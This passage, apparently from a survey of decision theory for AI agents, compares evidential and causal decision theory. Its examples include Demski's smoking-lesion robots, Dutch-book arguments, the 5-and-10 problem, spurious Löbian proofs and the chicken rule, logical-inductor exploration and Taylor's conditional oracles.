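Christiano later called part of his argument wrong, or at least badly incomplete. An agent's decision may depend on facts that the agent cannot inspect. Erasing everything upstream of the decision amounts to treating those facts as known. But if the agent does not know them, its act can still be evidence about them, and EDT gives no reason to ignore that evidence. This objection generalises Lewis's complaint about the tickle defence.

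### Robots that do not know what they want

The AI researcher Abram Demski designed an example, the "smoking lesion steelman", to show what can go wrong when an agent lacks access to an input. In ordinary versions of the smoking lesion, the lesion makes people smoke, but an evidential agent who believed the story would not smoke, so it is unclear how the correlation could arise among such agents. In Demski's example, the correlation arises from the agents' own choices.

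A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to find and destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100.

Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an action. The belief module has no information about the utility function and no access to the other module's workings. A robot therefore acts on its desires without knowing what they are. The robots also explore by taking each action with a small forced probability ε.

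A causal smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of being on the list whatever it does. It values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. For an evidential smoke-lover, the values depend on what other robots do:

- If smoke-lovers usually smoke and the others almost never do, smoking is nearly certain proof of being on the list. Smoking is worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so smoke-lovers abstain.
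- If nobody smokes except by exploration, smoking proves nothing. The values are then −40 and −50, as for the causal robot, so smoke-lovers smoke.

The only stable result lies between these, where smoking raises the probability of being on the list by 10 percentage points, from about 50% to about 60%, which exactly cancels the pleasure. This happens when smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times as often as the forced rate ε. Almost all of them give up a pleasure that would not have harmed them, and the hunter still destroys them.

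One reply to Demski changes the payoffs so that CDT fails instead. Suppose the robots do not mind being destroyed, but smoking makes a robot terribly ill later unless the hunter destroys it first. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 if the robot is on the list and −90 if it is not, and abstaining is worth 0. The other robots have no reason to smoke. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only robots on the list choose to smoke, so smoking is worth about 10, and it smokes. A causal smoke-lover that gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains, even though every smoke-lover is on the list and would gain by smoking.

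Defenders of CDT can retell this story so that caution looks sensible. In their version, a magic sword helps good people do heroic deeds but gives evil people a lifelong itch. Someone who is good but doesn't know it, and who thinks most people are evil, seems right to leave the sword alone. If she noticed a warm feeling at the thought of heroism, she could infer that she was good, but the example rules out that self-knowledge.

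Connecting the robots' two modules would end the disagreement in both versions, because smoke-lovers would know that they were on the list and would smoke under either theory. Demski accepts that the robots are badly designed, but thinks the flaw is a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems and a fair model of people's ignorance of their own values. The example is therefore consistent with the view that the two theories agree for agents that know their own reasons, and it shows how badly an agent can do without that knowledge.

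### A Dutch book against disagreement

Demski also argues that an agent is irrational if the two calculations disagree. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he claims to have a Dutch book against any agent whose *counterfactual expectation* for an act differs from its conditional expected utility. The counterfactual expectation is the value the agent assigns to the act by asking what would happen if it did it. A Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose it money whatever happens.

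The adversarial offer of Oesterheld and Conitzer provides a convenient example. Whichever $1 box the buyer chooses has a 75% chance of being empty and a 25% chance of holding $3. Suppose a causal buyer thinks himself equally likely to buy either box. When choosing, he values box 1 at $0.50, but his conditional expectation for buying it is −$0.25. A bookmaker who knows only these figures and his probabilities can exploit him:

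1. Before he chooses, she offers him a ticket for 20 cents. If he buys box 1 and it is empty, the ticket pays him $1.50. If he buys box 1 and it is full, he must pay her $1.50. If he does anything else, the ticket is void.
2. He is not yet choosing, so he uses his ordinary conditional probabilities. Given that he buys box 1, the ticket is worth 0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50 = $0.75. There is a 50% chance that he will, so he values the ticket at 37.5 cents and buys it.
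3. As he chooses, she offers to buy the ticket back for 10 cents. He now treats box 1 as equally likely to be full or empty, so the ticket is worth nothing if he takes that box. It is also worth nothing if he takes the other. He sells.

He has lost 10 cents whichever box he picks. Unlike the original offer, the method can be added to any problem where the two expectations differ for an act the agent might perform.

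The argument depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the agent gives the act a nonzero probability just before choosing. According to *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the loss is proportional to that probability, so an unlikely act costs the agent almost nothing. The argument is therefore weaker in Newcomb's problem itself. If a causal agent is certain to take both boxes, the two theories agree on the expected value of taking both, which leaves no disagreement to exploit, and the agent will pay nothing for a ticket that depends on its taking one.

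The bets must also leave the probabilities of the acts unchanged, and the agent must value the ticket as a bystander would before the choice but by causal reasoning during it. A causal theorist may say that the agent gains information when it considers an act. Demski answers that the agent makes no observation between the two trades, and that someone who will sell a bet back at a loss whatever happens should never have bought it. That is true, but a causal agent that foresees the second trade can refuse the first without giving up CDT.

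Demski supports the same conclusion with an argument about learning. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018), he proposes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should not contain errors that experience could systematically correct. In a coin-matching game where the opponent sees the agent's move first, the agent always gets 0. But on one way of assigning counterfactuals, the other move would always have won 1. An agent that reasons this way values each move at ½ however many times it loses. If it could decline to play and receive ¼, it would keep playing because it wrongly expects ½. An evidential agent that understands the game expects 0 from either move and takes the ¼.

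Here too the argument covers only acts that the agent continues to take. An agent cannot learn from experience that it is wrong about an act it never tries, so the two theories might agree about the value of every act that an agent following either one performs and still recommend different choices.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, reaches a related result about the counterfactual form of CDT. If an agent does A, the statement "if I were to do A, S would hold" is true exactly when S is true. An agent that learns it has done A must therefore give the statement the same probability as S itself, which is P(S | A), so the causal and evidential probabilities agree. Causal theorists can accept this and maintain that the probabilities from before the act are the ones that matter for choice.

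Demski thinks that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones in real situations, but he does not conclude that agents should simply use EDT. He thinks agents should not compute the counterfactual expectations from the conditional ones, because EDT seems to go wrong in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, where a proof about its own act leads an agent to avoid a safe crossing. He has not yet constructed a theory that makes the two match in another way.

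### When it is better to do nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that the two theories differ even in everyday cases with no hidden common cause to condition on. Suppose your computer freezes about once every three weeks and you know nothing about repairs. It seems clear that you should leave it alone, for two reasons:

- Leaving the computer alone will not change its chance of working properly.
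- Trying to fix it will lower that chance.

Vassend argues that an evidential agent cannot accept both. In EDT, the natural way to express the first claim is that P(works | leave alone) equals P(works). But the overall probability is an average of the conditional ones. If the computer has a 2/3 chance of getting through the week when left alone and a 30% chance after an amateur repair, and you are 10% likely to attempt one, then

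P(works) = 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63

which is less than 2/3. Leaving the computer alone thus counts as raising its chance of working. CDT avoids this because doing nothing leaves the causal system, and the agent's original probabilities for it, exactly as they were.

The proof has a gap. Vassend says the proof requires only that it be mathematically possible to assign probabilities to an agent's own acts, not that the agent actually do so. But one possible assignment gives leaving the computer alone a probability of 1, and then the two claims are consistent. They contradict each other only if the agent assigns interference a probability above 0.

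Even when it does arise, EDT recommends leaving the computer alone, because 2/3 is more than 30%. Vassend objects that an evidential agent then cannot set its overall probability by the computer's record, and must let its beliefs about the computer depend on its beliefs about itself. This seems a minor problem. The record shows how often the computer works when nobody tampers with it, so it is evidence for the 2/3. An agent that might tamper with the computer should be less confident overall that it will work.

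In Vassend's more abstract example, a mechanism works when two parts, U and X, are in the same position. U is equally likely to be up or down, and X follows it, say, 90% of the time. If the agent forces X up, the parts match only half the time. But an agent that conditions on "X is up" calculates a 90% chance that they match, because X moving up by itself is evidence that U is up. To get the right answer, an evidential agent must condition on "I forced X up" and know that its own interference is unrelated to U.

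Vassend anticipates this reply and argues that such probabilities covertly depend on causal knowledge. He says that if evidential theorists may use causal reasoning to choose their conditional probabilities, EDT can copy any causal verdict and the debate becomes empty. Evidential theorists can answer that an agent might learn the 50% figure by watching what happens when people force X. In Christiano's terms, its beliefs would then fit the causal diagram. But an agent without such a record needs another source for the figure, and Vassend is right that people usually get it by thinking about causes.

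### Copies and predictors again

Self-knowledge does not remove every disagreement between the two theories. In the earlier example, two identical programs can each take $1,000 or send the other $1,000,000. Even if each knows its complete source code and all its inputs, it doesn't know its output until it finishes calculating, though it knows that its copy will produce the same one. Conditioning on every input leaves P(copy sends | I send) at 1, so an evidential program sends the million. A causal program that counts only physical effects takes the thousand.

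Two calculators doing the same long multiplication in different cities show the same kind of correlation. Someone who knows exactly how both work, but has not done the multiplication, can learn what one will display by looking at the other. Christiano concludes that a diagram of physical causes does not fit the beliefs of a reasoner that has not finished its calculations, so his first condition fails. Adding the result of the calculation to the diagram, as a cause of both displays or of both programs' choices, can restore agreement. A causal program that sees itself as setting that result will also send the million. This is the reverse of the tickle defence, since here CDT gives the evidential answer.

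Demski draws a sharper boundary by supposing that an agent knows its own policy and explores at random. For example, the agent might know that it will take the thousand except in the 1% of cases where exploration makes it send. If its copy explores using different random numbers, sending is evidence only that the agent drew an unusual number. The copy will still take the thousand 99% of the time, so both theories recommend taking it. If the two programs share their random numbers, each sends exactly when the other does. An evidential program then values sending at $1,000,000, and the theories disagree again.

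The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's predictor. An agent can see something as correlated with its act only if that thing carries information about the act that the agent lacks. An evidential agent therefore has no reason to take one box if the predictor knows no more than it does about what it will do, even if her record looks impressive to outsiders, but it does have a reason if she can foresee its random numbers. Demski thinks that EDT therefore recommends two boxes much more often than people suppose. His argument depends on the random numbers, however, because an agent that is certain of its choice and never explores gives the other act a probability of zero, which leaves that act's conditional expected utility undefined.

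## Why an evidential agent cannot easily judge an action it will not take

An evidential agent that is certain it will not perform an act has no conditional expected utility for that act. People seldom face this problem, because they are rarely certain what they will do while still deciding. A computer program may face it often, since it may be able to work out its own output from its source code.

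### What an evidential program needs

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes decision theories as procedures that a machine could follow. The agent has a model of the world. For each action, it builds a modified copy of the model, called a "hypothetical", to represent how things would look if it took that action. It then calculates its expected utility in each hypothetical and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The theories differ in what the model contains and how the agent modifies it. For EDT, the model is a probability distribution P, and the agent modifies it by conditioning on the action.

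The difficulty lies in P. The agent is part of the world it models, so P must include probabilities for the agent's own actions, and those actions are the output of this same program when it runs on P. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that their formula for EDT does not specify how to construct a consistent P of this kind.

An evidential agent cannot judge an action by listing every possible world and calculating what happens in each, because the calculation would never finish. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* explains that each possible world contains a running copy of the program, which would have to list every possible world before it could act, and so on without end. A causal agent avoids this loop, at least when the world contains no predictors or other copies of it, because an intervention sets the action from outside and the model can ignore the embedded copy's output.

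An evidential agent instead needs a P that already matches what the program will do when given P. Mathematicians call such a P a fixed point. A decision can have several fixed points, and in some of them the agent chooses badly.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. Nobody has predicted its choice, and no hidden cause affects both the choice and the payoff. The agent is a deterministic program that knows its own source code. An ideal reasoner gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so with this knowledge it would be certain of its own choice. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5.

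Its estimate for taking the $5 is 5. For the $10, it needs the probability of receiving $10 given that it takes the $10:

P(receive $10 | take $10) = P(take $10 and receive $10) / P(take $10) = 0/0

This is undefined, so what the program does next depends on its code. It might use an arbitrary number such as 0, or it might skip any action with a probability of zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares's formula does. Either way, it takes the $5. Its prediction about itself was correct, so it observes nothing that would make it change its model, and it can go on taking the $5 forever. This problem with conditioning on impossible events is the argument for CDT that Christiano at first left out.

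The problem disappears if the agent gives the $10 any positive probability at all. Call that probability δ. The agent receives $10 whenever it takes the $10, so the probability of doing both is also δ, and the estimate is

10 × δ/δ = 10

This holds whether δ is one half or one in a billion. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* therefore calls the bad solution extremely unstable and uses that instability to build an evidential agent that takes the $10.

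The agent can also be at a good fixed point, where it is certain of taking the $10 and has no sound estimate for the $5. People are often in roughly this position. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may be able to picture herself taking the $5 only by supposing she has gone blind. This supposition is absurd but harmless, because it gives her no reason to take the $5. For the formal agent, however, an equally absurd supposition can keep it making the wrong choice.

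### Whether a little noise is enough

The natural reply is that no real machine is perfectly deterministic. In the comments on Christiano's *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, one reader suggests adding random noise to the agent's actions and letting the noise shrink to zero, much as calculus finds the limit of a ratio whose numerator and denominator both approach zero. The reader thinks this would fail only if the answer depended on how the noise was added, which they consider unlikely.

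An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows that the value an evidential agent assigns to an action can depend on what would cause it to take that action. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes it and makes it take the option it decided against, and it must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose that, according to the agent's model, it always decides on the $1. Then it takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, so it values the $100 at 100 − 1,000 = −$900, however rare the rays are. It therefore takes the $1, which makes the model accurate.

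Now let *r* be the probability that the agent takes the $100 because of a ray, and *s* the probability that it does so for any other reason. Its estimate for the $100 is

100 − 1,000 × r/(r + s)

If *r* and *s* are equal, this comes to −$400. If *s* is a hundred times *r*, it is about $90. The agent takes the $100 once *s* is more than about nine times *r*. If both probabilities shrink to zero, the estimate can approach any value from −$900 to $100, depending on how fast each shrinks. Noise guarantees that the estimate exists, but it is sensible only if the noise comes from a source with no important side effects.

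Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an evidential agent is "at the mercy of her priors", the beliefs it starts with, including those about itself. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an evidential agent takes one box if it is at all unsure what it will choose. But if it starts out certain that it will take both boxes, it cannot consider taking one, so it takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977) with the general point that sufficiently extreme beliefs about itself can lead an evidential agent to do anything, whatever it knows about the world.

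They also suggest that Jeffrey's ratifiability test and Eells's version of the tickle defence work by pushing the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero. That seems unfair to Jeffrey, whose agent can still compare both acts after deciding, because it might fail to carry out its decision.

In the cosmic ray problem, a causal agent's choice doesn't depend on its beliefs about itself. If someone tells it that it takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, it takes the $100 anyway and so proves the statement false. Defenders of EDT can answer that an agent has no good reason to start out so sure of choosing the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing on Joyce, reply to this sort of defence that if somebody else must find the best action and then convince the agent that it will take that action, the choice was not made using EDT. But the agent in the cosmic ray problem needs much less help than that,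 because a designer could solve the problem by giving each bill a substantial starting probability, without knowing which bill was better.

### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

Some researchers have tried to avoid the division by zero by using proofs instead of probabilities. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that searches for formal proofs of how much utility it would get if its program selected a given policy. One advantage of this design is that the agent does not need to be told where it is in the world. If the world contains three copies of the program, a proof about the program's output covers all three.

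These agents can also fail the 5-and-10 problem. Consider a program that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it will take the $5, even though this rule looks safe. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

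1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. So is the second half, because in formal logic "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can itself carry out this reasoning.
4. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
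5. So a proof of S exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

This proof contains no logical error, but it is *spurious* because the agent rejects the $10 based on a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its beliefs before its observations.) The paper describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and follows the proof's advice if it is valid. A malicious supplier can mislead this agent using only valid proofs.

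Looking at the shortest proofs first helps in the simplest case, since it is easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But in a more complicated world, a genuine proof of what an action yields may be very long, while the spurious proof is hardly any longer than before. The agent would then find the spurious proof first.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. A proof system that proves only truths therefore cannot contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The rule also blocks the argument above. The system can no longer prove that finding S leads the agent to take the $5, because it cannot prove that the earlier search will not already have made the agent take the $10.

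*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the agent can still misjudge an action it will not take because of facts that go along with its choice. Suppose the agent pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to choose that number. From a brain scan, one might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will choose the $5. One could also prove that if it chose the $10, it would picture a 10 and not a 5. Assuming that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the $10 is worthless. A similar argument works with a perfect predictor's forecast in place of the mental picture.

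This objection seems to overlook how close those facts are to the forbidden proof. If the agent pictures only a 5, and would picture a 10 if it chose the $10, then it does not choose the $10. An agent that searched a little further would find this proof, and the chicken rule would make it take the $10. The danger is that a limited search might find the spurious proof but miss the slightly longer one that triggers the rule. In the comments on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, one reader asks whether a proof of the second kind must be at least as short as the first, and is told that this is doubtful.

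The chicken rule does not carry over directly to an agent with perfect probabilities about itself. Suppose an evidential agent takes any action whose probability is exactly zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. If it is certain it will take the $5, the rule makes it take the $10, and vice versa. If it is uncertain, both its estimates are correct, so it is sure to take the $10 and should not have been uncertain. No probability is consistent with what the agent does, just as neither "true" nor "false" fits the sentence "this sentence is false". A proof-based agent avoids this problem because its proof system can leave open what it will do.

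A drawback of that escape is that the only imaginable worlds in which a proof-based agent takes the action it rejects may be ones where ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. These worlds still give the right payoffs in the 5-and-10 problem, but it is much less clear that they would be a good guide to the results of untaken actions in general.

### The trader who never loses

Agents can rarely prove what their actions will lead to and usually have to learn it from experience. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how the 5-and-10 problem also arises for an evidential agent that learns.

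His agent gets its probabilities from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. These can include statements about a program's output. The algorithm works like a betting market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay one unit if a given statement turns out to be true, and the price of a contract is the probability the algorithm assigns to that statement. Traders that bet well become richer and have more influence on later prices.

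On each day n, the agent takes either the $5 or the $10. Its utility U is the amount divided by ten, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent uses the market to estimate its expected utility given each action. It takes the $5 if the estimate for the $5 is higher, and otherwise it takes the $10.

The market sets these figures through conditional contracts. A contract on U given that the agent takes the $10, bought at 0.2, pays U − 0.2 if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, the contract is void and nobody gains or loses. Traders can build such a contract from ordinary bets. For any statement X and condition C, buying one unit of "X and C" and selling 0.2 units of "C" nets zero whenever C is false.

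Garrabrant then supposes that one trader starts with most of the market's wealth:

1. The trader spends everything on conditional contracts that push the estimate for the $5 to about 0.5 and the estimate for the $10 to about 0.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The contracts on the $5 are settled at 0.5. The trader had priced them correctly and loses nothing.
4. The contracts on the $10 are void, so the trader loses nothing on them either, although its price was completely wrong.
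5. The next day, the trader still has all its wealth and does the same again.

The agent takes the $5 every time. A wiser trader might see that the $10 is worth 1 and buy contracts on it at the absurdly low price. But its contracts are void too, so it never earns enough to correct the estimate. (The construction assumes that the market learns each day's result before the next decision. If the results take longer, the trader can use the same trick on a suitable subset of the days.)

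The market can avoid division by zero by giving the action of taking the $10 a small positive probability, but the estimate is still wrong. A tiny probability was enough in the original problem because the agent already knew that taking the $10 yields $10. This agent has to learn that, and it gets no evidence about an action it never takes.

One reader of Garrabrant's post suggested adding traders rich enough to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher, replied that this would not help. The bad trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10, and keeping the market's probability for that action above a minimum does not make the agent take it.

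Eisenstat also pointed out that this example has an easier solution. The agent's code and the payoffs are simple enough to prove that taking the $10 yields a utility of 1. If the inductor gives proven statements a probability of 1 and follows the rules of logic, it will correctly estimate the utility of taking the $10. The example is meant to represent harder problems where no such proof can be found. It is also a worst case, since nothing suggests that a typical logical inductor would contain one dominant trader with such a peculiar strategy. Eisenstat justifies using worst cases by arguing that the behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse in detail. He expects the problems that worst cases reveal to matter for superintelligent agents but calls this a difficult question.

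### Exploration

If an agent cannot learn about actions it never takes, the obvious remedy is exploration, the occasional forced actions that Demski gave his robots. Garrabrant's version chooses a small number ε and adds two rules that come before the comparison of estimates:

- If the market's probability for the $5 is below ε, take the $5.
- If the market's probability for the $10 is below ε, take the $10.

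This is a chicken rule for probabilities. When the market's probability that the agent will take the $10 falls too low, the agent takes it. The rich trader's contracts are then no longer void. It sold claims on a utility of 1 for almost nothing, so it loses nearly the full amount on each. Once it has lost enough, better traders set the estimate. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of its decisions.

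The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. If it could, it might learn that the $10 is valuable on exploration days and conclude nothing about ordinary days. The rules above prevent such foresight because they apply only when the market assigns the action a low probability.

One objection to exploration is that some actions are too dangerous to try. An agent that makes ten thousand decisions a day and explores in one out of a thousand will take about ten forced actions daily. Garrabrant notes that even rare bad actions could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Lowering the exploration rate ε makes accidents rarer but also slows learning.

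He considers another problem more serious. An agent that explores can take an action either because it looks best or because a rule forces it, and the consequences may differ. In a comment on Demski's *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (abramdemski, 2017), Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of an agent that betrays a partner. If the partner knows the betrayal was only a random experiment, it may forgive the agent and keep cooperating. The agent then learns that betrayal goes unpunished. Exploration has given it a well-defined conditional probability, but a misleading one, because the partner would punish a deliberate betrayal.

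Garrabrant describes the effect of exploration in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to copy the agent's choice. Both begin by cooperating, but the agent's exploration rule occasionally makes it defect. The opponent cannot foresee this and cooperates, so the agent does better than it would have by cooperating. The agent learns to defect more often, and the opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too. Both end up worse off than when they cooperated. But on any single day the opponent's choice is independent of whether the agent explores, so the agent never finds evidence that its own defection led to the worse outcome.

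### Exploring against a predictor

Garrabrant makes the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent receives

A + 100 × P(A = 5)

where A is the amount it takes, 5 or 10, and P(A = 5) is the market's probability, just before the choice, that it will take the $5. The agent thus gets a little more for taking the $10 but a great deal more for being *expected* to take the $5. Suppose that ε is 0.01. The payoffs when the market is as confident as it can be in either direction are roughly these:

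| | Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Market expects the $5, P(A = 5) = 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Market expects the $10, P(A = 5) = 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

In each row, taking the $10 is better by 5. If the agent usually takes the $5, its occasional experiments with the $10 pay 109 instead of 104, so it starts to prefer the $10. As it takes the $10 more often, the market comes to expect this, and the payoffs fall towards those in the bottom row. The agent's experiments with the $5 now pay 6 instead of 11, so it has no reason to go back. Its payoff settles at about 11, or about 10 if ε is very small. An agent that could be relied on to take the $5 would receive 5 + 100 = 105.

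This may not be a failure of EDT. On each occasion the agent can look up P(A = 5) before it acts, so its action gives it no further evidence about that number. Given what it knows, the $10 is worth 5 more. This is the tickle defence, and causal theorists would approve of the choice. But people who are drawn to EDT because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem will be disappointed, because once exploration supplies the estimates that EDT needs, the evidential agent behaves like a causal one.

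As with Demski's two programs that share their random numbers, the result would be different if the predictor could foresee the exploration. It would then expect the $5 on exactly the days when the agent was going to take it. Taking the $5 would pay 5 + 100 = 105 and taking the $10 would pay 10 + 0 = 10, so the agent would learn to take the $5. (The other obstacle in the title of Garrabrant's post arises when the agent has observed something that its predictor has not.)

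Kokotajlo suggests avoiding exploration by treating conditional probabilities as basic, rather than defining P(S | A) as a ratio, so that they can have values even when P(A) is zero. Demski replies that this helps somewhat, but that the agent must already know a good deal about its situation to choose good values. The formalism alone allows the agent to value taking the $10 bill at either 10 or 0.

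Demski agrees that exploration can mislead, but he suspects that it reveals something important about how agents should think about actions they do not take. He compares exploration with a proof-based design called modal UDT, which behaves like an exploring agent whose exploration rate has shrunk to zero. The agent never takes the other action in the real world, but takes it in the strange mathematical worlds that its proof system cannot rule out. According to Demski, this works only when the agent knows the logical structure of its situation, and an agent that has to learn that structure must sometimes actually explore.

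### What the causal agent supposes instead

CDT always gives a definite answer in the 5-and-10 problem, which is an advantage for anyone writing a program. A CDT agent intervenes on its own action, finds that taking the $10 would yield $10, and takes it, whatever it previously expected to do.

But a deterministic causal agent also has to suppose something impossible. If its code and its circumstances lead it to take the $10, it can take the $5 only if something breaks a law of physics. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* notes that such a breach might have important consequences besides changing the action. The causal agent ignores these by fiat. Ignoring them is harmless in a choice between two bills, but it caused the trouble in Ahmed's bets on the past and the laws.

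Yudkowsky and Soares find the same flaw in how causal agents think about predictors. A causal agent that has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor will say that it would have got nothing if it had taken only one. But that could only happen if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

They show how much an agent can lose this way with a version of Death in Damascus in which Death predicts people perfectly. The agent values survival at $1,000,000. For $1, someone offers it a random coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Letting the coin choose the city would give the agent a 50% chance of survival. As with the two boxes in the adversarial offer, a causal agent always thinks at least one of the two cities offers a 50% chance of survival or better. The coin looks no better than that, so the agent keeps its dollar and dies. An evidential agent expects to die in whichever city it chooses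 without the coin, so it buys the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares favour functional decision theory, which is meant to avoid both kinds of mistake, but it also requires the agent to suppose something impossible. Asking what would follow if a fixed decision procedure gave a different output for the same input is like asking what else would be true if 6,288 + 1,048 did not equal 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false mathematical statements. They therefore assume that someone gives the agent a diagram showing what depends on the procedure's output. They say that perhaps the largest open problem for their theory is how an agent could work out such a diagram from observation and experiment.

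## Attempts to build an evidential agent that chooses well

Each of these theories requires supposing something impossible about the actions an agent rejects. Researchers who want to keep the evidential rule have tried to give it a sound conditional estimate for every action, including those the agent will never take.

### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's design relies on the bad solution to the 5-and-10 problem being unstable. If the agent has even the slightest doubt that it will take the $5, it assigns the correct value to the $10. Her agent gets its probabilities from an imaginary black box called a conditional oracle. It queries the box to learn whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5, then takes the bill with the higher conditional probability of winning.

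The box must correctly answer questions about programs that consult it, so its answers affect the facts they describe. Taylor deals with this by making the answers random. She allows only finitely many programs and questions, so there are finitely many possible answer sheets, each with one answer to every question. The box draws a sheet from a probability distribution, and every program reads from that sheet. The distribution determines how likely each program is to take each action, and therefore which answers are correct.

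One distribution is *truthful about* another if its sheets correctly describe what the programs do when their sheets come from the other. It is not enough for a distribution to be truthful about itself. If the agent always takes the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, so any answer about what happens given that it takes the $10 counts as truthful, and the box could go on recommending the $5.

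Taylor therefore adds a stricter requirement, in four steps:

1. Start with the distributions that give every answer sheet some probability, which she calls *fully mixed*. Some sheets tell the agent to take the $10 and others the $5, so under these distributions it sometimes does each.
2. For each fully mixed distribution, find the distributions that are truthful about it.
3. Extend this matching to all other distributions by taking limits. Distribution E is a proper response to D if a series of fully mixed distributions approaches D while distributions truthful about them approach E. Any mixture of proper responses to D also counts as one.
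4. Accept only a distribution that is a proper response to itself. Taylor calls such a distribution *reflective*.

The acceptable box is thus always right, and it is also a limit of boxes that are slightly wrong.

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective distribution exists. Suppose a rule assigns each point of a suitable region a set of points in the same region. The theorem says that some point belongs to its own set if no set is empty, each set contains all mixtures of its members, and the relation between points and members of their sets is preserved under limits. Step 3 ensures that Taylor's rule meets these conditions. The proof does not give a practical way to find the distribution.

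It follows that the agent takes the $10. Taking the $10 counts as a win and taking the $5 as a loss. Under any fully mixed distribution, the agent takes each bill with nonzero probability, so its chance of winning is 1 given that it takes the $10 and 0 given that it takes the $5. A truthful box must therefore recommend the $10 with certainty. Limits and mixtures of such boxes also do so, including the reflective box.

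Game theorists use a similar device, called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both win a prize only if both choose A. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But if each player might occasionally slip and choose the other option, however rarely, A becomes the better choice for both. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium keeps only the outcomes that remain as the chance of a slip shrinks to zero. Taylor's agent likewise never slips, but it judges the action it rejects by nearby cases in which it slips and takes that action.

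Taylor later found a problem that defeats her agent. Her basic design handles two actions, so she split a choice among three into two stages. The first part of the agent either takes a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second part, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. Clearly the first part should pass and the second should choose 1. But consider a fully mixed distribution with these probabilities:

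| First part | Second part's choice, if it gets control | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1/2 | 98.98% | 1/2 |
| Takes 0 | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| Passes | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Takes 0 | 1/2 | 0.01% | 0 |

Given that the second part chooses 1, the first part has almost always taken 0, so the expected payoff is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. Given that the second part chooses 1/2, the expected payoff is about 1/2. A truthful box therefore tells the second part to choose 1/2 and the first part to pass. The same holds if the 1% shrinks to zero and the 0.01% shrinks faster. In the limit, the first part always passes and the second always chooses 1/2 instead of 1, because of a threat that the first part never carries out and has no reason to.

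Standard trembling-hand equilibrium excludes this outcome because the players' slips are independent. If the first part's slips were independent of the second part's choice, choosing 1 would be worth exactly twice as much as choosing 1/2. Taylor's limits allow correlated slips, and an evidential agent takes those correlations into account. She suggests that a box that could give more than two answers might fix the three-action case, but she considers the problem serious for any sequence of decisions and for games in which several players share a payoff.

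### Exploration that a predictor can foresee

An agent that learns cannot consult a perfect box, so it must get its estimates another way. Ordinary exploration makes an evidential agent take both boxes if the predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore. This happens in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent.

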